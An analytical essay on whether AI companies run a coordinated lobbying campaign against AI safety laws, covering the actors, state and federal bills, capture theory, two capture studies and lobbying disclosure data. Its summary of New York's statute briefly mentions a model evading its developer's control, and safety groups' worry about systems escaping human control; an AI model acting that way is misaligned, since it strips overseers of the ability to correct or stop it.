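# Lobbying Against AI Safety Regulation: Is There a Coordinated Campaign, and Does It Distort Legislation?

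## The claim, the parties and the laws in dispute

Lobbying against AI safety regulation is the effort by AI companies, their investors and their trade associations to stop, weaken or override laws meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Such laws mostly require developers to test their models, publish the results, report dangerous incidents, or pay for damage their models cause. In 2024 the news outlet Politico reported on a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. According to Politico, the campaign was persuading Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a mortal danger and that strict rules would let China take the lead from America. In 2023 Politico had reported influence in the opposite direction, with money from the foundation Open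 Philanthropy steering Washington towards strict rules.

Politico cited a change of tone in Congress as evidence that the 2024 effort was working. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had earlier said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was supposed to stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, called federal licences for the most advanced models the wrong path. This is fairly weak evidence of influence. A careful legislator could arrive at Lieu's reason unaided. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so he already had views of his own. He has since sponsored the main House bill that would put safety duties on AI developers. The bill would also override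 state laws, which much of the industry has been asking for.

### Who is involved

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. State law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's statute sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds.

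Google and Meta also belong to a wider group of large technology firms, along with Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia. These firms sell the chips, cloud computing and software that AI depends on. A chipmaker could lose customers because of a rule about training models, even if the rule doesn't apply to chipmakers.

Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) matters most. Its chief Washington lobbyist, Collin McCune, is regularly the first outsider whom senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides call when they consider a move that could affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Because the outlet's sources are current and former aides, the report is good evidence that the firm has access to policymakers, but not that it controls their decisions.

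Trade associations speak for many companies, so a member can oppose a bill without signing a letter in its own name. The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, is one example. Its top lobbyist, Craig Albright, described educating members of Congress as "the primary thing that we do" in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies and investors also hire the same outside lobbyists. A Washington lobbyist named Mehlman represents both IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and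 Upstarts*.

The supporters of regulation are at least as mixed. AI safety groups, such as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, worry chiefly about catastrophes like engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Consumer groups, labour unions and civil liberties groups care more about privacy, discrimination, jobs and children. Safety groups and these other groups often oppose the same bill for different reasons. In June 2026, a House draft proposed freezing some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also rejected it, mainly because of the loss of state consumer protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections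 for Three Years* (2026).

Officials are on both sides of the dispute. The news agency AP described a loose network of state legislators who once worked in technology and who use group chats and video calls to trade ideas for bills and for handling the lobbyists who oppose them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, used to work at Google, and Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who wrote that state's frontier AI law, at the data company Palantir. The Trump administration, meanwhile, helped to block Fiefia's bill in Utah. A fair account has to distinguish a White House letter to a state senate from industry lobbying, even if industry had influence with the White House.

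The companies disagree among themselves, sometimes bitterly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, an election group that has spent money against Bores. Anthropic has committed $20 million to election spending, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), and its money backs candidates who favour safety rules. An older split is over openness. Meta and IBM have released models for anyone to download and alter, so they had more to fear from licences, or from liability for what other people do with a model, than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Not every rule is contested. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. So the general claim that "the AI industry opposes safety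 regulation" is false, and a useful version has to specify the company and the rule.

### The legal instruments

Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, is any communication meant to influence officials' decisions. US federal law covers only part of this. Paid lobbyists who pass certain thresholds must register, and they or their employers must report every quarter how much they spent and on which issues. *AI Lobby Expands*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a filing shows that an organisation tried to influence AI policy, but not in which direction or how much of the effort went to AI rather than the company's other business. Filings also leave out advertising and campaign contributions.

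A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Sludge reported in February 2026 that one super PAC, Leading the Future, had $125 million in funds and that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs.

Issue-advocacy nonprofits don't have to name their donors when they campaign on policy, and critics call their spending dark money. If one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and public records usually don't show who funded the nonprofit.

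Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can do it expressly, with a clause listing what states may not regulate, and courts can also find it implied where a state rule conflicts with a federal one. An express clause can set either a ceiling or a floor on how strict state rules may be, and most of the current argument in Congress is about which to set. For example, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If Congress set 15 days as a ceiling, it would override New York's stricter deadline, whereas a 15-day floor would override only state deadlines longer than that. A moratorium is the most basic kind of preemption, since it blocks state rules and need not replace them with federal ones.

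Supporters of a single rule argue that differing state laws are costly to follow and can contradict each other. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data a company would need to make them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small firms suffer most from such conflicts. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia, also on the panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. All three said that AI needs more oversight.

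A president has weaker tools. Butler has argued since December 2025 that no executive order can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), and the order issued that month does work indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

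### The laws

The state frontier laws cover a narrow range of harms. New York's defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it; or evaded its developer's control in a way that raises the risk. The House draft of June 2026 used nearly the same definition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Chatbot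 rules for children and laws against biased hiring software fall outside this definition, but a broad enough preemption clause would cover them too.

California's SB 1047 was the first and most demanding of the bills in dispute. It would have required safety precautions before training began and exposed developers to lawsuits over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems while smaller models might be just as dangerous (Kiowa County Press, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*). He then turned to an expert working group. Later bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Successful lobbying could explain that shift, but so could legislators accepting a fair objection,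 and the veto alone is not enough to tell which.

California's second attempt, SB 53, became the model for others. Illinois built on it and on New York's law, and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audits start a year after the rest of the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

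The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It bans some practices, regulates "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow national authorities as the official reasons, and adds that the amendment brought new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

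It is less clear how far the Trump administration has used its December 2025 order. In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* found no indication that the White House had challenged a state's AI law in court or withheld money. But in November Broadband Breakfast mentioned suits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced with a milder law in May, before any court ruled. In October the Justice Department folded the task force into a new body with a wider brief, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

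| Law or proposal | Main content | Status in early December 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety precautions and liability for developers of the largest models | Dead: governor vetoed it in 2024 | Kiowa County Press |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | The Paypers |
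| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a new state oversight office | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and the final amended version on 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mondaq |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties plus yearly independent audits | Governor signed it in July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Latham & Watkins |
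| Federal moratorium | Ten-year halt to state AI laws, inside a budget bill | Dead: Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding penalties against states with "onerous" AI laws | President signed it on 11 December 2025; task force since merged into another | ExecutiveGov |
| Great American AI Act | 269-page House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models | Draft of 4 June 2026; its authors split it into separate bills | Saxena |
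| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties; limits on state laws in those areas | In the House since 23 July 2026; not passed, and under revision | Broadband Breakfast |
| EU AI Act | Banned practices, duties for general-purpose models, rules for high-risk uses | Partly in force; fines for general-purpose model providers possible since August 2026, high-risk duties due December 2027 and August 2028 | Legal 500 |

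In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft proposal in March 2026 that would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

The FRONTIER Act is the entry most likely to change soon. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the three areas it covers. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

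## What would count as a coordinated campaign, and as capture

The charge that AI companies run a coordinated campaign that distorts the law contains three claims: that the companies act jointly, that their action changes what officials do, and that the change is for the worse. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others. For example, a large spending total is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show whether the spenders planned anything together or whether any legislator changed a vote.

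### Degrees of coordination

Coordination runs from none at all to hidden control by one actor, and every degree of it has an innocent look-alike.

| Degree | Evidence that establishes it | Innocent pattern that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate actors with similar interests | Each actor's own statements, and a reason of its own for holding the position | Actors who oppose the same bill for unrelated reasons |
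| 2. Open coalition | A public launch, a member list or a joint letter about the law in question | Membership of a trade association that a company joined for other purposes |
| 3. Shared funders, staff or consultants | Donation records, lobbying registrations or job histories that overlap during the dispute | A small pool of specialists who all have many clients |
| 4. Common direction | Plans, budgets, instructions or testimony that one person or group decided what several actors would do | Actors who copy each other's public arguments or react to the same hearing |
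| 5. Concealed direction | The same evidence, plus proof that the director hid its role | A nonprofit that lawfully keeps its donors private and makes its own decisions |

Evidence of coordination is weaker the more often it would turn up if the actors had never spoken to each other. Similar messages would turn up very often. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, suggest that firms unite easily behind deregulation because lower costs help nearly all of them, whereas a rule that keeps out new competitors helps some firms and hurts others. If that's right, AI companies would sound alike on deregulation even without contact.

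The AI industry's total political spending is reasonable evidence that AI money weighs heavily in elections, but poor evidence that the donors share a single purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders. But these donors back rival networks, which fought an advertising war over how to regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

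An open coalition is easy to identify because its members announce it. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to argue for an "open science" approach to AI, which put them at odds with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A launch doesn't show how much the members do together afterwards, or whether all of them care about a given bill.

It is ordinary for clients to share a lobbyist. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 2,136 individual lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023 and 3,410 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, an average of about 1.6 AI clients per lobbyist (*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*). Mehlman, the lobbyist who represents both IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, also works for the Technology CEO Council and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, according to Bloomberg Government. This overlap would be stronger evidence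 of coordination if he had worked for two clients on the same bill at the same time.

Shared funding is usually stronger evidence, since donors who pay into one fund have chosen to work through the same organisation. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman did this with Leading the Future. The group also has common direction, in that it has one strategy. Its advertisements discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, and may not mention AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). But this is direction within one organisation. As of February 2026, Meta had its own super PACs; Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had their own corporate committees; and Nvidia had none. A claim that the whole industry is under common direction would need evidence that somebody set the plans of these separate bodies.

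OpenAI's role is less clear. Its global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group that Brockman funds, but the AI companies stress that they are independent of the political groups, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both could be true, because someone can help to design an organisation without running it.

Concealed direction is the hardest to prove, and secret donations alone don't prove it. The network on Anthropic's side, for example, received millions from donors whose names are not public, in addition to the company's own money. Those donors may have no say in how the network spends their money. Proving that they do would usually take a contract, a leaked message or an insider's account.

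An open coalition that plans its lobbying together is a coordinated campaign, and it is legal. Safety advocates form such coalitions too. Critics who use "coordinated campaign" as an accusation usually mean that the same people direct several groups, or that whoever directs them is hidden, so they need evidence for whichever they allege.

US election law uses "coordination" much more narrowly, to mean a super PAC working with a candidate's campaign. Two companies could fund the same super PAC and agree on its strategy without "coordinating" under that definition. So a group that denies coordinating with candidates hasn't answered the charge that its donors act together, and proof that they do is not evidence of an election offence.

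On this evidence, Politico was right in 2024 to call the campaign "loosely coordinated". It consisted of an open coalition, which included IBM and Meta, and more loosely connected actors who wanted similar things. IBM and Andreessen Horowitz have shared a lobbyist, but this is a weak link because sharing lobbyists is common. Neither the coalition nor the shared lobbyist connects Nvidia or Charles Koch to the others. The campaign also represented only part of the industry, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the other side of the argument over openness. Showing that the campaign had a common direction would require more evidence, such as a joint plan or budget.

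### Regulatory capture

Writers usually trace the theory of regulatory capture to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he never used the phrase in his 1971 article. That article, *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He argued that voters rarely prevent such arrangements because voting on each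 issue would take far too much time and effort, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler tested the idea on the limits that US states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in states' limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This fits his theory, but he mostly inferred influence from who gained. The railways' influence was plainer in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry only half the load of a truck serving one.

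Opponents of AI laws now use this argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that such rules then protect established firms. On this view, a large developer's support for strict rules is a reason for suspicion.

Carpenter and Moss also describe the opposite process, corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest requires. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Critics of AI lobbying fear something similar for state AI laws. However, Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters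 have some control over legislators. An act of Congress overriding state AI laws would therefore be harder to call capture than an agency ruling with the same effect.

Both sides in the AI dispute can therefore accuse the other of capture, and a strict standard of proof is useful. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the idea "much-abused" and asked for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss supply some. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A person who alleges it should:

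- state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this standard, a rule isn't captured just because it suits the industry. Officials may have made a mistake, or the benefit may be a coincidence or a by-product of a good rule. For example, a duty to publish safety plans might add little work for a company that already publishes them, and still be worth having. Showing that a firm had a motive to influence the rule isn't enough to establish capture either, since nearly every regulated firm has one.

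Even a frank private document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railroads' side as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party. Similarly, a leaked AI lobbying plan could establish what a company wanted, but not that the plan worked.

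One objection to this standard is that hardly any accusation could meet it. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, but even there they find proof of intent and action elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, and defend it by arguing that people currently see capture far too often. That seems reasonable for scholarship, but companies seldom publish their strategy, so a failure to prove capture in AI lobbying is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

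Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful than it could be, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better served by scrapping the rules or replacing them completely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common, and that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured. Stigler's followers often argued for deregulation because they had found capture, but that conclusion doesn't follow if the capture is weak.

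In ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, then asking whether later policy serves their intent. This works fairly well for an agency applying a law, but it helps much less in most disputes over AI safety regulation, which are about what the statute should say.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

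*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024, the team held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, about US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The team approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

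| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss, for example by presenting AI as a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, or at dinners, panels and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers through funding, posts and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release mainly favourable ones | 9 |
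| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence policy through the news media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking engagements | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that write technical standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

These are counts of expert opinion, and the list that the experts saw probably prompted some of the answers, so the counts are best used as a guide to where to look. They also predate the large AI super PACs. Few interviewees named donations in early 2024, though one more expected them to become important.

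Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but the majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, the concern that Stigler and Dickinson raise. One think-tank economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. A former congressional staffer disagreed, arguing that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Both arguments have some force, because training costs may keep newcomers out of the very top tier anyway, but a costly rule could still hurt a smaller company that is already close to it.

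Two European interviewees said that larger companies may have more control over a trade association's decisions, and one expert interviewee thought that governments defer to anything that looks like an industry consensus. If so, an open coalition with a long list of members could give a false impression of how many companies hold its view.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked at news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

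- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move between government and industry;
- market influence, such as enlisting small firms to oppose a policy;
- elusion of law, such as disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

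They then applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five were drawn at random from a set that researchers had collected by hand, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and elusion of law.

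About half of the articles (49) contained an argument that the team classed as an attempt to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race. Arguments about competitiveness came fourth, at 12%.

The figure of 249 depends partly on the readers' judgment. Two members of the team read each article independently. Before they discussed their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and had none in common in 35. Exact matches are hard to reach with 27 options, so the 21 is not too worrying. The 35 is more serious, because it means that two people who had worked on the same definitions agreed on no mechanism in a third of the articles.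 They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels on which they could not agree. This removes simple mistakes, but another team might well have arrived at a different total.

The choice of articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 hand-collected articles (40%) and about two of the 75 Reuters articles (3%). The researchers drew the first set from articles about regulation and capture, so a high figure was likely. The Reuters figure doesn't measure how much lobbying took place either, because most lobbying happens in private and is never reported.

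The list is also much wider than the dispute over AI safety regulation. Many of the instances concern alleged breaches of copyright, privacy or competition law. Others, such as lobbying and private meetings, amount to capture on Wei and colleagues' definition only if they produce a result against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is primarily descriptive, does not measure the extent of capture, and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. In their public summary, however, they write of "Big AI's control of narrative and regulation", which goes well beyond those results. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics and the arguments that accompany them, but people misuse it when they cite it as proof that the industry has captured AI policy.

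### Three meanings of distortion

Capture refers to a lasting pattern, so a single bill calls for a more modest test, which is distortion. Legislation is distorted when influence moves it away from a stated standard. Any side can cause this. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that unions and activists can also shape rules to serve their own interests. A foundation that funds AI safety work can do the same.

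One possible standard is that influence distorts a law if it leads legislators to decide differently than they would have with accurate and reasonably complete information. An engineer who explains why a required test can't work improves the decision, even if an AI company pays her. A company that hides test results makes the decision worse, and so does a campaigner who exaggerates a risk. To show this kind of distortion, one would look for a false or missing fact and for signs that it affected the legislators' decision.

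Another standard is public preference, under which influence distorts a law if it moves the law away from what the public wants. In a Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cited in February 2026, 58% of US adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. That is evidence of a general wish for regulation, but little evidence of whether people would support yearly audits or a 72-hour reporting deadline, or of how much they care about AI compared with other issues.

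The last is the public interest. By this standard, influence distorts a law if it leaves people worse off. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure the public interest, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, and do not choose between them. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A cost-benefit calculation for AI safety regulation also needs an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given law would reduce the danger, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

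These standards can give different answers about the same bill. Accurate testimony might persuade legislators to drop a popular rule that would have achieved nothing, which goes against public preference but leaves people no worse off. If a false claim about costs defeated a bill that would have done harm, legislators would have been misled but the public would be better off.

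## Counting lobbyists and spending from disclosure records

Most claims about the size of AI lobbying rest on reports that lobbyists file with Congress under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Anyone can search these reports.

### How to read a federal lobbying report

An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who run the register. Those sums are trivial for a large company. But a person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months, a threshold that Inside Political Law (2025) describes as relatively high. A chief executive who dines with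 senators twice a year falls below it, so the company doesn't have to list him as a lobbyist.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), covering January to March 2026, has the main fields of every quarterly report:

| Field | Anthropic's entry | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Anthropic in both places, because its own staff lobbied | What any outside firms did, since they file separately |
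| Expenses | $1,560,000 | How much went to any one issue |
| General issue areas | Computer industry, science and technology, defence | Which area took the most work |
| Specific issues | 16 entries under each of the first two areas, 11 under defence | Which side the company took |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | Which officials, and how often |
| Lobbyists | Seven people, three of whom list earlier government jobs | How much time each spent |

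Only one of the 16 entries, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", plainly covers AI safety regulation. Others concern export controls, health care, energy for data centres and the Census Bureau's budget. Two mention the military's "acceptable use policy" for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the military over how it could use the company's models. That dispute may explain a good part of the quarter's spending. The law doesn't require a breakdown by issue, so we can't tell whether Anthropic spent most of the $1.56 million on safety rules or almost none of it.

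Filers don't have to say whether they support or oppose a bill either. Anthropic and Nvidia (2026) both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on export controls, for the same quarter. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has publicly fought such limits, but their reports don't show this disagreement.

Some companies disclose even less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025. It describes the main issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and names no bill.

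To count AI lobbying, researchers search the issue descriptions for words such as "artificial intelligence" and then count the lobbyists on every report that matches. This count combines very different kinds of work. A *Lobbying Report* signed by Stacey Scholl (2026) would add four lobbyists, though its only subject, "Engaging with a new custom AI platform", has no visible connection to safety law. A *Lobbying Report* signed by Jeffrey H. Starr (2026) would add seven lobbyists who work for safety advocates, including two former members of Congress. Its subjects include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", a bill on reporting AI incidents, and public funding for research on AI alignment.

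Narrower keywords don't solve the problem. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier found that "safety" matched records about child protection as well as the control of dangerous AI systems. Nearly all the matches for federal preemption came from financial companies, since few people had connected preemption with AI before mid-2025.

### Public Citizen's count

The most widely quoted figures come from Public Citizen. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House records from 2020 to 2025 for reports that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centres. They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 13,699 federal lobbyists that year, so these people made up 26% of the total. In 2022 the figures were 1,332 people and 11%.

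Annual growth in the number of people lobbying on AI has slowed, from 66% in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, to 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Part of the slowdown is probably due to the group's size, since it already includes a quarter of all lobbyists and can't keep growing at the earlier rate for long.

The broad search terms inflate the total only modestly, because nine in ten of the 2025 lobbyists matched on a report that mentioned AI itself. Dropping data centres and autonomous vehicles from the search would still leave about 3,200. The search also misses some relevant work, such as lobbying for data centres that a company describes only as "energy infrastructure". A bigger problem is that one mention of AI is enough for a lobbyist to be counted, so someone who spent the year on drug prices and raised AI in one meeting counts the same as someone who worked only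 on AI.

Tanglis and O'Grady also counted clients, and pairs of a lobbyist with a client:

| What they counted | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Clients | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 | More than tripled |

Counting lobbyist-client pairs captures growth that a headcount misses. If a lobbyist with one AI client takes on four more, the number of lobbyists stays the same, but the number of pairs rises by four. But anyone who mistakes pairs for people will overestimate the size of the workforce. Sludge made this mistake when it reported that the number of lobbyists had "skyrocketed to 6,110", which is a count of pairs, though the same article also gave the correct figure of 3,570.

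Dividing pairs by clients gives five or six lobbyists per client in both years. So the increase came mainly from more organisations lobbying on AI rather than from each one using more lobbyists.

Corporations and their trade groups account for 5,016 of the pairs, or 82%, and unions, universities and advocacy groups account for the rest. This is the report's most useful finding for the dispute over AI laws, because it suggests that officials hear from business far more often than from anyone else, although the number of pairs doesn't measure the number of meetings. An 82% share also doesn't quite support the report's statement that "nearly all the voices" represent corporate interests.

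Most of these businesses are not AI companies. Software and services firms make up about 200 of the more than 1,000 clients and 29% of the corporate pairs. Meta and Google are classed under media and entertainment, which adds only 54 clients. The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business association, had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The medical device maker Medtronic had 30, and Walmart and Nvidia each had 28. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the report's table of the 31 largest clients. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now". If so, the count partly measures how widely AI has spread through the economy.

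Tanglis and O'Grady put the growth in the number of lobbyists on data centres alone from 2022 to 2025 at nearly 500% in their summary but 449% in the body of the report. The higher rate is probably right, because the body and Sludge both give a rise from 68 lobbyists to 406, which is 497%. Growth of 449% would have produced only about 373. The discrepancy looks like a slip and doesn't affect the main count.

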